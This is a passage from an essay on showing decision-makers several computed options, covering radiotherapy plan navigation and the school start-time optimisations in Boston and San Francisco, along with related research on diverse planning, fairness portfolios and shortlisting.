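These figures assume that the reviewer's errors don't depend on the computer. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) examines what happens when they do. In its main example, an algorithm shortlists k of n possible labels for a medical record, and a doctor picks one. Exactly one label is best, and both the doctor and the algorithm rank the labels imperfectly. The probability of a ranking with d pairs in the wrong order is proportional to e^(−φd), where φ measures accuracy.

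If the doctor and the algorithm are equally accurate and rank independently, a shortlist of two finds the best label more often than either would alone. A doctor who anchors completely on the algorithm treats its ranking as the truth and makes errors around it. The pair then always does worse than the algorithm alone, however long the shortlist, because the doctor adds mistakes but no information. In simulations of partial anchoring, a shortlist could still help if the anchoring was weak or the list was short.

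The doctor's accuracy matters more than the algorithm's. With three labels and a shortlist of two, a doctor who ranks all three labels correctly 57% of the time can benefit from an algorithm that does so 48% of the time. Adding a less accurate doctor to a more accurate algorithm helps only if the two are almost equally accurate.

This warning concerns problems with one right answer and applies less directly to plural values. An algorithm that minimises cost has no information about evictions, so a reviewer who cares about them can contribute something even with poor judgement. But anchoring would remove that contribution too. Listing hospital sites from cheapest to most expensive can lead the reviewer to treat the order as a recommendation, and shuffling the list would be an easy way to guard against this.

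### Diverse plans for preferences nobody has stated

Researchers in automated planning, where software works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, faced the same problem earlier. In *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences* (2012), Nguyen, Do and colleagues distinguished users whose preferences are unknown from users whose preferences are partly known.

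When it knows nothing, they ask for k plans that are all at least d apart. They define distance in three ways: by the actions in the plans, by the states the world passes through, or by the causal links that record which action makes another possible. The action distance is the number of actions that appear in only one of the two plans, divided by the number that appear in either. If two plans share two actions and each has one of its own, they are 0.5 apart.

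They want distance between plans because people are less likely to be indifferent between plans that differ. Suppose a user likes two of five plans best, two second best and one least. If the user likes both plans in a pair equally, the pair includes a favourite half the time, compared with three-quarters of the time if the user prefers one to the other. The calculation is right, but it supports showing distant plans only if users tend to like plans with different actions unequally. For example, two delivery plans that use different lorries have different actions, but the customer may like them equally.

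In tests on logistics problems, sets whose plans were far apart in their actions were usually even further apart in their states and causal links. But sets built to differ in states or causal links were less than half as far apart in their actions. Action distance therefore seems the safest of the three when a designer doesn't know which kind of difference matters, though it was also the hardest to enforce. The tests measured distances and computing time, and no users chose among the plans.

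When the user's preferences are partly known, Nguyen and colleagues use them to judge a set of plans, instead of using the distance between plans. Suppose the user wants plans to be quick and cheap but has not said how much each matters. A plan's score is w × time + (1 − w) × cost, where lower is better and w could be anything from 0 to 1. For each value of w, they take the score of the best plan in the set, then average those scores over all values of w. They call this average Integrated Convex Preference.

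Their example has seven plans. One takes 12 units of time and costs 5, another takes 7 and costs 15, and a third takes 4 and costs 25. If every w is equally likely, the best single plan is the slow, cheap one, with an average score of 8.50 (lower is better). Adding the fast, expensive plan lowers the average to 7.36, and adding the middle one as well lowers it only to 7.32. None of the other four plans lowers it further.

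That result depends on the assumption that users trade time for cost at a constant rate. A fourth plan takes 10 and costs 12. It is Pareto-optimal, but no w makes it the best, so it adds nothing to the score. Yet it is the only one of the seven that suits a user with a deadline of 10 and a budget of 12.

Nguyen and colleagues tested two methods based on this measure on 60 planning problems, with up to ten plans in each set. On 57 of the problems, the better method beat a planner that only made the plans different from one another. They scored the sets with the same measure the methods were designed to improve, so the comparison shows how much partial knowledge of a user's preferences helps when it is correct, but not what happens when the preferences take a different form from the one assumed.

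### Covering a range of views about fairness

Generative curation and Integrated Convex Preference are both designed to do well on average, so a set can score well while serving people with unusual values badly. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum standard instead. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, or rule for acting, from numerical rewards. Each affected group has its own reward, and the problem is how to combine them.

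A social welfare function turns the groups' rewards into one number. Kim and colleagues consider the family of generalised p-means:

((x₁^p + … + x_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average of the rewards, which utilitarians favour. As p falls, worse-off groups count for more, and at minus infinity only the worst-off group counts. The N-th root of the product of the rewards replaces the formula at p = 0.

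Suppose one policy gives two groups 1 and 9, and another gives them 4 each. The uneven policy has the higher average (p = 1), 5 against 4, but the even policy is better for the worst-off group (p = −∞), which gets 4 instead of 1. The two policies tie at p = 0.5. A reviewer who sees both can choose the better one at any p. If these are the only policies available, showing just the even one guarantees at least 80% of the best achievable welfare at every p, while showing just the uneven one guarantees only 25%.

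Kim and colleagues call a set of policies an α-approximate portfolio if, for every p from minus infinity to 1, it contains a policy that achieves at least a share α of the best possible welfare. Their algorithm finds the best policy for a very low p, then searches for how far p can rise before that policy might fall below the share α. It adds the best policy at the new p and repeats the search until p reaches 1. The number of policies needed grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest, regardless of how many groups there are.

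They tested the algorithm on a simulated taxi service, on simulated disaster aid to 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, and on data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers and can phone only some of them. The table compares each portfolio with randomly picked policies by the lowest share of the best welfare achieved at any p they checked.

| Policies in the set | Disaster aid | Disaster aid, random | Health calls | Health calls, random |
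|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.534 | 0.924 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.568 | 0.982 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.591 | 0.982 | 0.589 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.627 | 0.994 | 0.635 |

Two or three policies were nearly enough in both cases. The taxi results were less steady. Three policies achieved 0.97, eight 0.87 and ten 0.99, probably because the learning algorithm is partly random and does not always find the best policy. All these shares are relative to a fixed collection of policies the researchers had already trained, so they do not account for any better policy outside it.

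The guarantee is strong for people who disagree only about p. But p-means treat all groups alike, so a policy that gives older mothers 9 and younger ones 1 has the same score at every p as a policy that does the reverse. The guarantee can therefore hold for a portfolio that includes only one of these policies, even if the reviewer thinks the group it disfavors has the stronger claim. The guarantee also doesn't cover values that are missing from the rewards.

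### A reviewer with settled values

All these designs assume that the reviewer's values exist before the options appear. Li and Zhu make this explicit by assuming that the reviewer picks the option with the highest true value. They do not require anyone to put a number on that value, and they cite evidence that people compare concrete options more reliably than they describe their preferences in the abstract. They also acknowledge that a reviewer may alter a recommended plan, and that a Gaussian model handles extreme reactions badly. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 million does not describe a council that would never build on a cemetery, whatever the savings.

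If a reviewer's values shift with the options shown, adding an option can change how much the reviewer values the others, and the calculations for the best of two, three or five no longer hold. A different problem arises when options are on a par, in Ruth Chang's sense, because ℓ is a single score and cannot represent parity. A reviewer may have good reason to want to see two such options, but the expected value of the best one does not account for that reason.

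## Radiotherapy: doctors choosing among Pareto-optimal treatment plans

Li and Zhu tested their option sets on simulated reviewers, but in radiotherapy, real doctors choose among computed plans, sometimes for patients they are about to treat. Doctors prescribe radiotherapy to more than half of all cancer patients worldwide, according to *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration* (2026).

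A beam aimed at a tumour also irradiates the tissue around it. A higher dose is more likely to destroy the tumour but also more likely to injure healthy organs, and sparing one organ can mean a higher dose to another. Craft (2013), in *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning*, notes that a patient with head and neck cancer can easily have more than ten organs to protect. Planners would ideally compare the chance of a cure with the chance of each complication, but clinical data are usually too limited to estimate these, so they compare doses instead. Craft writes that even with good estimates, the choice between a better chance of cure and fewer complications would be subjective and depend on the patient's preferences.

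In conventional planning, a physician sets dose goals and a planner adjusts the software's settings until the physician accepts a plan or time runs out. The physician may never learn how relaxing one goal slightly would have improved the plan elsewhere.

### Moving along the Pareto surface

Pareto surface navigation lets the physician explore these trade-offs directly by moving among the Pareto-optimal plans, which together form the Pareto surface. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, used a typical version:

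1. A planner sets limits that no plan may break, such as a maximum dose to the bladder, and lists the objectives to trade off.
2. Software computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans, up to about four per objective, by minimising different weighted sums of the objectives.
3. The physician moves a slider for each objective, and the software blends the computed plans and redraws the dose immediately.
4. The software converts the chosen blend into instructions for the treatment machine and recalculates the dose.

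Blending works because the dose at any point in the body is the sum of the doses from each part of the beams. Suppose one plan delivers 60 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) to one point in the rectum and 40 to another, and a second plan does the reverse. An equal blend delivers 50 to both, so its highest dose is lower than either plan's. A blend can still be slightly worse than a Pareto-optimal plan, so the software has to compute enough plans to keep that gap small.

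The first step determines which plans the physician can find. *Misconceptions Yield Misleading Results* (2025), a comment based on data held by the software company RaySearch, recommends an objective that rewards lower doses throughout the rectum. A common alternative measures only how much of the rectum receives more than a set dose, so reducing doses already below that level does not improve a plan's score.

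### A plan that no weights select

Suppose three plans have bladder and rectum harms of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). If the bladder has a weight of w and the rectum 1 − w, the weighted totals are 10(1 − w), 6 and 10w. The first and last totals add up to 10, so one of them is always 5 or less, and the middle plan never has the lowest total. Yet a physician who would rather cause two moderate injuries than one severe one would choose it. The middle plan is selected if the physician instead minimises harm to the bladder while keeping harm to the rectum below 7.

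No set of weights could select the fifth hospital site, which cost 108 million, for the same reason. But radiation doses, unlike hospitals, can be blended. If harm is proportional to dose, combining half of each extreme plan gives (5, 5), which is better for both organs than the middle plan's (6, 6), so nobody should want the middle plan. When every blend is allowed and the harms are convex, meaning that a blend never does more harm than the average of its parts, every point on the Pareto surface can be reached with some set of weights.

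The problem returns when a plan has to be simple. Craft points out that blending two five-beam plans can produce a ten-beam plan. If the limit is five, the blend is not allowed and (6, 6) may be the best compromise. Searching for such plans directly is hard because there are about 8.3 million ways to choose seven beam angles out of 36. Craft recommends navigating a surface of plans with many beams and simplifying the chosen plan afterwards. Simplifying usually changes the dose very little, but a drastic simplification can give the patient a noticeably different plan from the one the physician chose.

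### Faster planning and better plans

Craft (2010), in *New Directions and Clinical Applications of Multicriteria Optimization*, reported an early comparison of navigation with conventional planning, and Craft, Hong and colleagues followed it with a full paper in 2012. The comparison covered five patients with brain tumours and five with pancreatic cancer. Conventional planning took two to three hours, while navigation took about 15 minutes in total. The navigated plan was almost always better and never worse. However, the two methods also used different software and beam-placement rules.

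Blinded studies found similar preferences. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, Wala, Craft and colleagues (2013) replanned nine prostate cases and showed two oncologists the dose data without saying which plan was which. Both rated the navigated plan above the original in all nine cases, and the two sets of plans covered the target equally well.

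*Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* (2024), a later study of stomach cancer, found a smaller saving in time. Active planning took a median of 37 minutes instead of 91, though the dose to the target was slightly less even. In *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025) examined a similar trade-off by replanning ten throat cancer cases. They wanted to spare the muscles used in swallowing and to measure how much this would reduce coverage of tissue treated as a precaution.

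Planning can also improve without a doctor choosing among plans. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* (2026) describes software that automates prostate cancer planning, from computing the Pareto-optimal plans to finishing one of them. In a small sample, its plans were at least as good as manual ones and spared most organs better. In *Automated radiotherapy planning for volumetric modulated arc therapy in lung cancer* (2025), four physicians compared automated and manual plans for 15 cases. They preferred the automated plan in 34 of 60 ratings and the manual one in 13. Much of the advantage in the earlier comparisons may therefore have come from better optimisation.

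### A thousand plans for one patient

BRIGHT, a Dutch system for brachytherapy, gives clearer evidence about the choice between plans. In brachytherapy, a radioactive source travels through hollow needles placed in or near the tumour, and the software calculates how long it stops at each position. BRIGHT generates up to 1,000 plans and arranges them along a curve from the best protection of healthy organs to the best coverage of the target. In an earlier test of the method on 18 prostate patients, Maree, Luong and colleagues (2019) found that observers preferred a plan from the set to the original plan in 53 of 54 comparisons.

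*Towards artificial intelligence-based automated treatment planning in clinical practice* (Barten, Pieters and colleagues, 2023) covers the first 14 patients whose doctors used BRIGHT to plan their actual treatment. The team at first selected five plans from the curve for closer inspection, but soon cut this to three because the extra two slowed them down without helping.

In eight cases, the doctors used the tumour's location within the prostate to choose or adjust a plan. BRIGHT's objectives covered the prostate as a whole and did not include the tumour's location, so the doctors were acting on a value that BRIGHT did not model. The option set alone did not satisfy them, and they adjusted the chosen plan by hand for 13 of the 14 patients. BRIGHT had found plans that met every dose criterion for all 14, but after the adjustments, four of the final plans no longer did. In one, only 46% of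 the base of the seminal vesicles received the intended dose, against a goal of 95%. The doctors approved these plans anyway, presumably because they were pursuing something that the criteria omitted.

The curve also hid some differences between plans. BRIGHT combined 11 criteria into two scores, each based mainly on the worst result in its group. Two plans with the same score for protecting organs could therefore endanger different organs, and a plan that was better for the bladder but worse for the rectum might not appear on the curve at all. The doctors also couldn't see each plan's dose map while choosing from the curve, because they had to export their selection to another program first.

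In *End-user validation of BRIGHT with custom-developed graphical user interface*, Dickhoff, Kerkhof and colleagues (2026) added dose maps and side-by-side comparison to BRIGHT and tested the new version on ten past cervical cancer cases. In a blinded comparison, the team preferred the new plan for eight patients, and the difference was clinically relevant for four of them. It preferred the original plan for the other two, but those differences were not clinically relevant. The developers had also added a third objective, because clinicians found the dose patterns unacceptable in plans that met the official dose goals for cervical cancer. The clinicians could specify this requirement only after seeing plans that violated it.

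*Keeping your best options open with AI-based treatment planning* (2024) brings BRIGHT closer to MGA by proposing that oncologists be given several different near-optimal plans. It argues that no model can be perfect without a clear definition of the best plan.

### Different doctors choose different plans

In most of these studies, the planning method changed along with the person who chose. Müller and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of who chose. Specialist planners had used Pareto navigation to make the original plans for 22 patients, and the study asked physicians to navigate for themselves. This took the physicians an average of 10 minutes for prostate cancer and 16 for brain tumours. Two weeks later, each physician compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

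| Cases and judge | Physician's plan preferred | Planner's plan preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 brain, same physician | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 prostate, same physician | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 prostate, second physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The physicians preferred their own plan for only five of the 22 patients. These differences were not statistically significant, and the physicians considered all the plans acceptable. For one brain tumour, the physician wanted an average of the two plans.

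The plans still reflected different priorities. The physician's prostate plans exposed less of the rectum and bladder to high doses but covered less of the safety margin around the target. For one brain tumour, the physician let the brainstem dose exceed its limit to cover the target better. Planners usually treat such limits as fixed, so a planner would probably not have offered that plan.

Physicians also disagreed in other studies. In the lung cancer study, one physician preferred the manual plan in one of 15 cases, while two colleagues each preferred it in five. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* (2018) reports that navigation varies appreciably with a physician's experience. Craft notes that some clinics prefer a fixed procedure because it makes treatment consistent and reproducible. Disagreement does no harm if the plans are on a par. If one plan is better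 and a physician has misjudged it, the quality of treatment depends on who is on duty, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which is the case.

Only clinicians chose or rated the plans in these studies, although the consequences fall on patients. A patient who sings for a living might accept more risk elsewhere to protect the throat, but the physician can act on that only if somebody asks. Van Hienen, Offermann and colleagues (2024) found in *Bridging the care gap* that 88% of radiotherapy patients wanted to share in decisions about their treatment, while 23% had not experienced any choice at their first consultation. *To become part of the team* (2024) analyses interviews with 22 brain tumour patients about the decision between proton and conventional radiotherapy. Some felt involved, while others felt they were in the hands of their doctors. That decision was between types of treatment,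 but patients could also help choose a plan if a physician showed them two or three and explained the risks.

### Does the choice reveal hidden weights?

A monist could object that navigation only reveals weights the physician already had. Where blending works, the slope of the surface at the chosen plan gives an exchange rate between harms. If sparing the rectum one more unit of harm would add two units to the bladder, and the physician stops there, the physician seems to value the rectum about twice as highly. Software given that weight would have found the same plan without navigation.

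This is correct for a single patient and a convex surface. It fails for the physician who picks (6, 6) when no blend is available, because no weights select that plan. It can also fail from one patient to the next. Suppose a physician wants to keep the harm to each organ at 5 or less and has to choose among these plans, with harm to the bladder given first:

| Patient | Plans available | Plan chosen | Implied value of the rectum relative to the bladder |
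|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 10), (4, 4), (10, 0) | (4, 4) | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| Second | (1, 6), (4, 5), (12, 4) | (4, 5) | 3 to 8 |

The physician follows the same rule both times, yet no single weight produces both choices. The monist can replace the weights with a function that penalises any harm above 5. But as with the target in Özer and Wolfert's example, somebody has to know the threshold first, and a physician may discover it only by seeing what each patient's anatomy allows. In that case, the physician learns the exchange rate by looking at real options and could not have supplied it beforehand. Müller's physicians said that seeing the trade-offs helped them understand the cases, and one remarked during navigation, "that was a good deal".

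The physicians' later ratings are also evidence against the idea that each physician has fixed weights that a choice reliably reveals. Physicians who had such weights and navigated accurately should seldom have preferred the planner's plan to their own two weeks later, but they did in 12 of 22 cases. This doesn't refute the monist, since the physicians were new to navigation and may have missed the plan they wanted.

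I think unmodelled values are the more serious problem for reusing the weights. Suppose a physician accepts more harm to the rectum because the plan that harms it less would leave a cold spot, an area with too little radiation, on the tumour. Software that records only target coverage and harm to organs would infer that this physician gives the rectum unusually little weight. It would then expose the next patient's rectum to the same extra harm, even if that patient's cold spot was nowhere near the tumour. The doctors in Barten's study considered the tumour's location in eight of 14 cases, so this mistake could be common.

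### Asking for a plan in words

When there are too many objectives to compute a whole Pareto surface, interactive multi-objective optimisation can compute one or a few plans at a time. The user says what to change, and the optimiser searches again. In older versions, the user enters numbers, such as a target for each objective. ParetoChat (Ceyhan, 2026), developed at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, accepts ordinary language instead. A language model converts each request into settings for an optimiser, then reports the resulting plan and the settings it used.

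In Ceyhan's example, a user asks for a balance between cost and delivery time and gets a plan that costs 9,000 euros and takes 36 minutes. The user then asks for around 30 minutes and gets a plan that costs 25,000 euros and takes 34 minutes. When the user says this is too expensive and asks for something in between, ParetoChat finds a plan that costs 14,000 euros and takes 35 minutes. Making requests like these is much easier than setting weights, but the user never saw an available plan that took exactly 30 minutes and cost 100,000 euros.

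Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with another AI agent as the user. The agent did not know the formula for its preferences and could only look up a score for each plan it saw. On packing problems with three objectives and linear preferences, it examined about six plans per session with ParetoChat, compared with about 18 with each of two older methods. It found the best plan in one of 30 sessions with ParetoChat, seven with one older method and none with the other. When Ceyhan told the agent to continue for at least 15 rounds, it found the best plan in nine of 30 sessions with ParetoChat. With nonlinear preferences, ParetoChat's final plans were on average further from the best plan than either older method's on every type of problem. The scores depended only on the modelled objectives, so these tests cannot show whether ParetoChat helps people act on unmodelled values.

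Ceyhan also used ParetoChat to explore past decisions about which couriers should deliver which orders. The user asked twice for the minimum possible delivery delay, but ParetoChat only gave delay a high weight each time. It switched to strict minimisation only after the user named the method. The courier software accepted only weights or a strict order of priorities. Neither can reach a plan like (6, 6), so a user who asked for something between (0, 10) and (10, 0) would have got one of the extremes again.

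Ceyhan acknowledges that ParetoChat assumes its objectives cover everything relevant and has no systematic way to detect a missing one. A manager who rejects a courier plan as unfair to the couriers can therefore only ask for a different balance of delays and travel times. Ceyhan plans to infer managers' preferences from records of ParetoChat sessions and use those preferences in software that assigns couriers in real time. In those records, the manager's concern for fairness could look like a preference about delays.

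## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

A school timetable affects every family in a district, whereas a radiotherapy plan affects one patient. Boston and San Francisco both used optimisation to choose new start times for all their public schools, with help from some of the same researchers. Boston withdrew its plan in December 2017, about two weeks after approving it. San Francisco's plan took effect in August 2021, and its three start times still appear in the district's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26*.

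### How buses tie schools together

Districts save money by using each school bus several times a morning. Suppose a high school and two elementary schools each need ten buses. The district needs 30 buses if all three schools start at 8:30, but only ten if they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. Suppose the district then moves the high school from 7:30 to 8:30 to let its teenagers sleep longer. Two schools now need buses at the same time, so the district needs 20, unless the elementary school that started at 8:30 moves to 7:30.

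Boston had 125 public schools on a pattern like this, and transport took more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes a model for improving the timetable. Working out full bus routes for every possible timetable would take far too long, so the model estimates transport costs by considering schools two at a time. For each pair of schools and each pair of start times, it assigns a cost that is low if one bus can serve both schools with little idle time, then adds up these costs for the whole timetable.

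Other goals are also expressed as penalties for giving one school a certain time or two schools certain times. The software minimises a weighted sum of all these penalties, with weights that reflect policymakers' priorities. It starts from some timetable, picks a few schools at random and finds the best times for them while keeping the others fixed. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Changing the weights produces a different timetable.

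With these methods, the researchers found a timetable that needed only 450 buses, compared with 530 for optimised routes at the existing start times. But the district had goals besides reducing transport costs. More than 74% of its high-school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers. A third of its elementary students finished after 4:00.

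The district could not satisfy everyone's individual preferences. Parents and staff tended to favour starts between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely even within a single school, and each extra point on the district's satisfaction score could require dozens more buses. Starting in 2016, the district therefore asked people about their broader values. It settled on four objectives, which it wanted to pursue fairly: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-education students, and transport savings to spend in classrooms.

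### One timetable out of tens of thousands

The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district, which picked one timetable. That timetable cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6% and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. It also freed up to an estimated $18 million for classrooms. The Boston School Committee unanimously approved the reform on 6 December 2017. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, the committee's policy required all future timetables to optimise the agreed criteria.

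Families saw only the chosen timetable. It would change the hours of 84% of schools (*5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered*, Boston.com, 2017). Seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier (*Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*, Dorchester Reporter). A parent whose school's start would move from 9:30 to 7:15 said that children in its after-school programme would spend over 11 hours a day there (*Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests*, CBS News).

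Nearly 9,000 people signed an online petition against the changes. Boston magazine's *City Councilors Criticize Changes to Boston Public School Start Times* quotes a petition asking for changes "based on community input and not an MIT algorithm". The Boston Teachers Union published a statement that agreed most parents at earlier meetings had supported later high-school starts, but condemned the lack of transparency. Superintendent Tommy Chang first promised to revise the times by mid-January, then cancelled the changes for the coming year. He wrote that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

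None of the four objectives measured that disruption. If two timetables scored equally on all four, the weighted sum could not favour one that moved an elementary school by 15 minutes over one that moved it by two hours. Generating more timetables with different weights would not reliably help either, because that only changes how much each objective counts, and a timetable with only small changes would turn up by luck.

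Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, said that no school should have to change its start time by more than an hour from one year to the next. The model could have accommodated this with a very large penalty for any start time more than an hour from a school's current one. Bertsimas and colleagues likewise say that families' concerns can become objectives in the model. They add that an algorithm lets leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community". Boston's residents may have agreed on the broad goals, but they had not agreed on how to weight them, and many rejected the resulting timetable.

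A value can lose out in a weighted sum even when the model includes it. The Henderson, a fully inclusive school in the Dorchester neighbourhood, faced a much earlier start although special education was one of the four objectives. One critic at the school asked whether anyone had considered excluding it from the changes. Adding a limit to the model could have protected the school.

Both sides also appealed to fairness. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods started later under the old timetable, and the superintendent told a mostly white audience that only 10% of white elementary students started before 8:00, compared with 31% of black and 27% of Latino students, as WGBH (2017) reported. Letting the loudest families veto a new timetable could therefore preserve an unfair one. But the Boston NAACP, a civil rights group, opposed the plan, arguing that parents of colour were more likely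 to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours and less able to pay for after-school care. At one YMCA, care for two children until 6:00 already cost more than $700 a month. The district's own analysis found no racial or socioeconomic pattern in the changes, but that does not settle whether the plan was fair, because some families can't afford a change that would only inconvenience others.

### A spreadsheet for San Francisco

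San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help in December 2020. A new state law, Senate Bill 328, required that by July 2022 middle schools start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. Delarue, Zhen Lian and Martin describe their work on the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, they looked for timetables that were good enough and would not overrun the bus budget, rather than for the single best one. A much simpler estimate of transport costs let them produce an optimised timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They narrowed the choice to a few thousand good timetables and built a Google spreadsheet in which policymakers could tick boxes to impose constraints and see the best timetables that met them.

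The cruder estimate may have reduced the district's savings. In simulations for the Boston project, timetables that considered which schools a bus could conveniently serve in turn cost 11% less than those that only balanced bus routes across three start times. An extra cost of that size is reasonable if the faster model lets staff find a timetable they can defend, though the San Francisco model was not necessarily as crude as simple balancing.

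Delarue, Lian and Martin argue that the main obstacle in such projects is that researchers and district staff depend on each other. Suppose a computer takes 30 minutes to produce a timetable, but the two teams meet only once a week to discuss it. Cutting the computing time to 30 seconds saves almost no time overall, because the next timetable still waits for the next meeting. If staff can run the search themselves, they can reject a timetable, add a constraint and see another within a minute. Delarue, Lian and Martin therefore recommend investing in better interactive tools before faster algorithms.

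The spreadsheet also let staff act on concerns they noticed only after seeing a timetable. Doctors using BRIGHT had to adjust their chosen plan by hand, which sometimes broke the dose criteria. When a planner ticks a new constraint in the spreadsheet, the software searches again, and the result meets the new constraint as well as the old ones. This works only for concerns that have a checkbox, so someone still has to add one for anything the researchers did not expect.

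By April 2021 the district had assigned its 133 schools start times of 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together. In its announcement to families, the district estimated savings of about $3 million a year (SFUSD, 2021). The researchers later put the savings at nearly $5.5 million.

### What the 2022 survey found

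The abstract of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* cites "a comprehensive survey of approximately 27,000 parents and staff" as evidence that the approach worked. In a 2025 press release, *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times*, the journal's publisher, INFORMS, says a survey of nearly 28,000 families and staff found majority approval. A reader could easily conclude that 27,000 people answered.

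The San Francisco survey almost certainly did not receive 27,000 responses. Patel, in *Surprise?*, an undergraduate research presentation at Georgia Tech, counts 6,304, of which 531 left the satisfaction question blank. According to the district's survey page (SFUSD, 2022), the district would email a unique link to all elementary and K-8 (kindergarten to eighth grade) families and staff. The 27,000 figure is therefore probably the number of people invited, which would make the response rate about 23%. Patel's response rates for individual schools, all below 50%, also support this. At those rates, 27,000 responses would have required more than 54,000 invitations, in a district with just over 50,000 students including those in high school.

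The respondents, mostly parents, rated the new times from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). The average was 3.26, slightly above neutral.

| Group | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Parents who got their third-choice time | 1.84 |
| Parents who got their second choice | 2.73 |
| Parents who got their first choice | 4.09 |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 2.90 |
| African American | 2.98 |
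| Race not stated | 3.11 |
| Filipino | 3.14 |
| White | 3.24 |
| Two or more races | 3.25 |
| Asian | 3.41 |
| Pacific Islander | 3.68 |

Patel reweighted the answers to match the district's population by race, school and other characteristics, which moved the average by at most 0.04. This suggests that the mix of respondents had little effect on the average, but reweighting cannot correct for nonresponse if the other 77% held different views from respondents of the same race or school.

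Parents' answers varied far more with the start time they got than with their race. Parents who got their first choice and those who got their third differed by 2.25 points, almost three times the largest gap between racial groups. The survey is therefore weak evidence for the interactive method, because parents who got the time they wanted would probably have been satisfied however the district had chosen it, and the survey did not test another timetable or another way of choosing. It also left out high schools, whose students stood to gain the most sleep. *Breaking the Early Bell*, a statewide study, found that the law increased the share of students sleeping at least eight hours by 13%.

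### Why San Francisco's plan survived

Families in San Francisco, like those in Boston, saw only one finished timetable, so San Francisco's success can't be explained by families having a choice. They also had less time to prepare than families in Boston. The district announced the new times on 25 May 2021 and introduced them on 16 August.

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with new times | 84% | 62% |
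| Largest changes | 17 schools at least two hours earlier | 15 schools by an hour or more |
| Earliest start for children | 7:15 | 7:50 |
| Notice for families | about nine months | 12 weeks |

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, say that Boston failed because stakeholders felt excluded, and that San Francisco's tools let parents and principals explore the options. Other accounts mention only policymakers or district leaders as users. Parents may have had some access, but the announcement gave them a result without asking them to choose among alternatives.

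The reviewers in both cities were mainly officials. San Francisco's officials could explore options themselves, which may have helped them find a less disruptive timetable. According to INFORMS, they could see how each option affected existing routines, costs and community preferences. If so, they could see the kind of disruption that Boston's four objectives left out.

Boston's model may have needed only one more term, as a monist would reply, but the form of that term matters. In the simplified version of San Francisco's problem that Drossman and colleagues study, one objective is to minimise the average change in start times. Moving 17 schools by two hours produces the same average as moving 34 schools by one hour, but Wu's limit would rule out only the first. Boston's officials had expected some opposition, but they learned how strongly people objected to the largest changes only by publishing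 a timetable. They might have learned this without a public defeat if they had shown families several timetables before the vote.

San Francisco's circumstances also made the change easier. Its schools had been teaching online, and most had already changed their hours for the pandemic, so the new timetable disrupted fewer settled routines. Opponents in Boston could get what they wanted by keeping the existing timetable, but the law required San Francisco's high schools and middle schools to change any illegal start times by July 2022. The two cities differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much of San Francisco's success came from the spreadsheet.

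### Maps that helped people find their preferences

A second San Francisco project gives better evidence of why officials might need to see options before stating what they want. In 2018 the district began to redesign how it assigns children to elementary schools, aiming for diverse schools, shorter journeys and more predictable assignments. In December 2020 its board approved a system of zones, each with several schools, in which families would apply to general programmes only within their own zone. The board did not draw the boundaries. Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer observe in *Optimization Meets Participation* that leaving them undrawn postponed the difficult arguments about trade-offs. Boston's committee had likewise agreed easily and unanimously on criteria.

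Jeloudar and colleagues found that stakeholders struggled to list all their important constraints in advance. Some constraints depended on local geography, such as a hill or a motorway between a home and a school, and people often recognised a conflict between goals only when they saw a map. The researchers therefore alternated between two steps:

1. A stakeholder sets goals and limits, such as how evenly the zones must balance different groups of students.
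2. Software draws maps that meet those limits, and the stakeholder revises the limits after looking at them.

In a single session, a stakeholder can build a set of good maps that make different trade-offs. The researchers then simulate which schools families would choose under each map, because a diverse zone can still contain segregated schools. Maps with six large zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved students in them. Maps with 18 small zones did not reduce segregation but tended to keep children closer to home. No map could fully achieve both integration and proximity, largely because of where different groups live.

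San Francisco's experience is stronger evidence than Boston's that people form preferences by looking at options, because the researchers watched stakeholders revise their constraints. It is weaker evidence about ordinary families. In an earlier draft, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo explained that they had identified the constraints in close collaboration with district staff. The district has also delayed the new system beyond the 2026–27 school year, so there is no final boundary map to judge yet.

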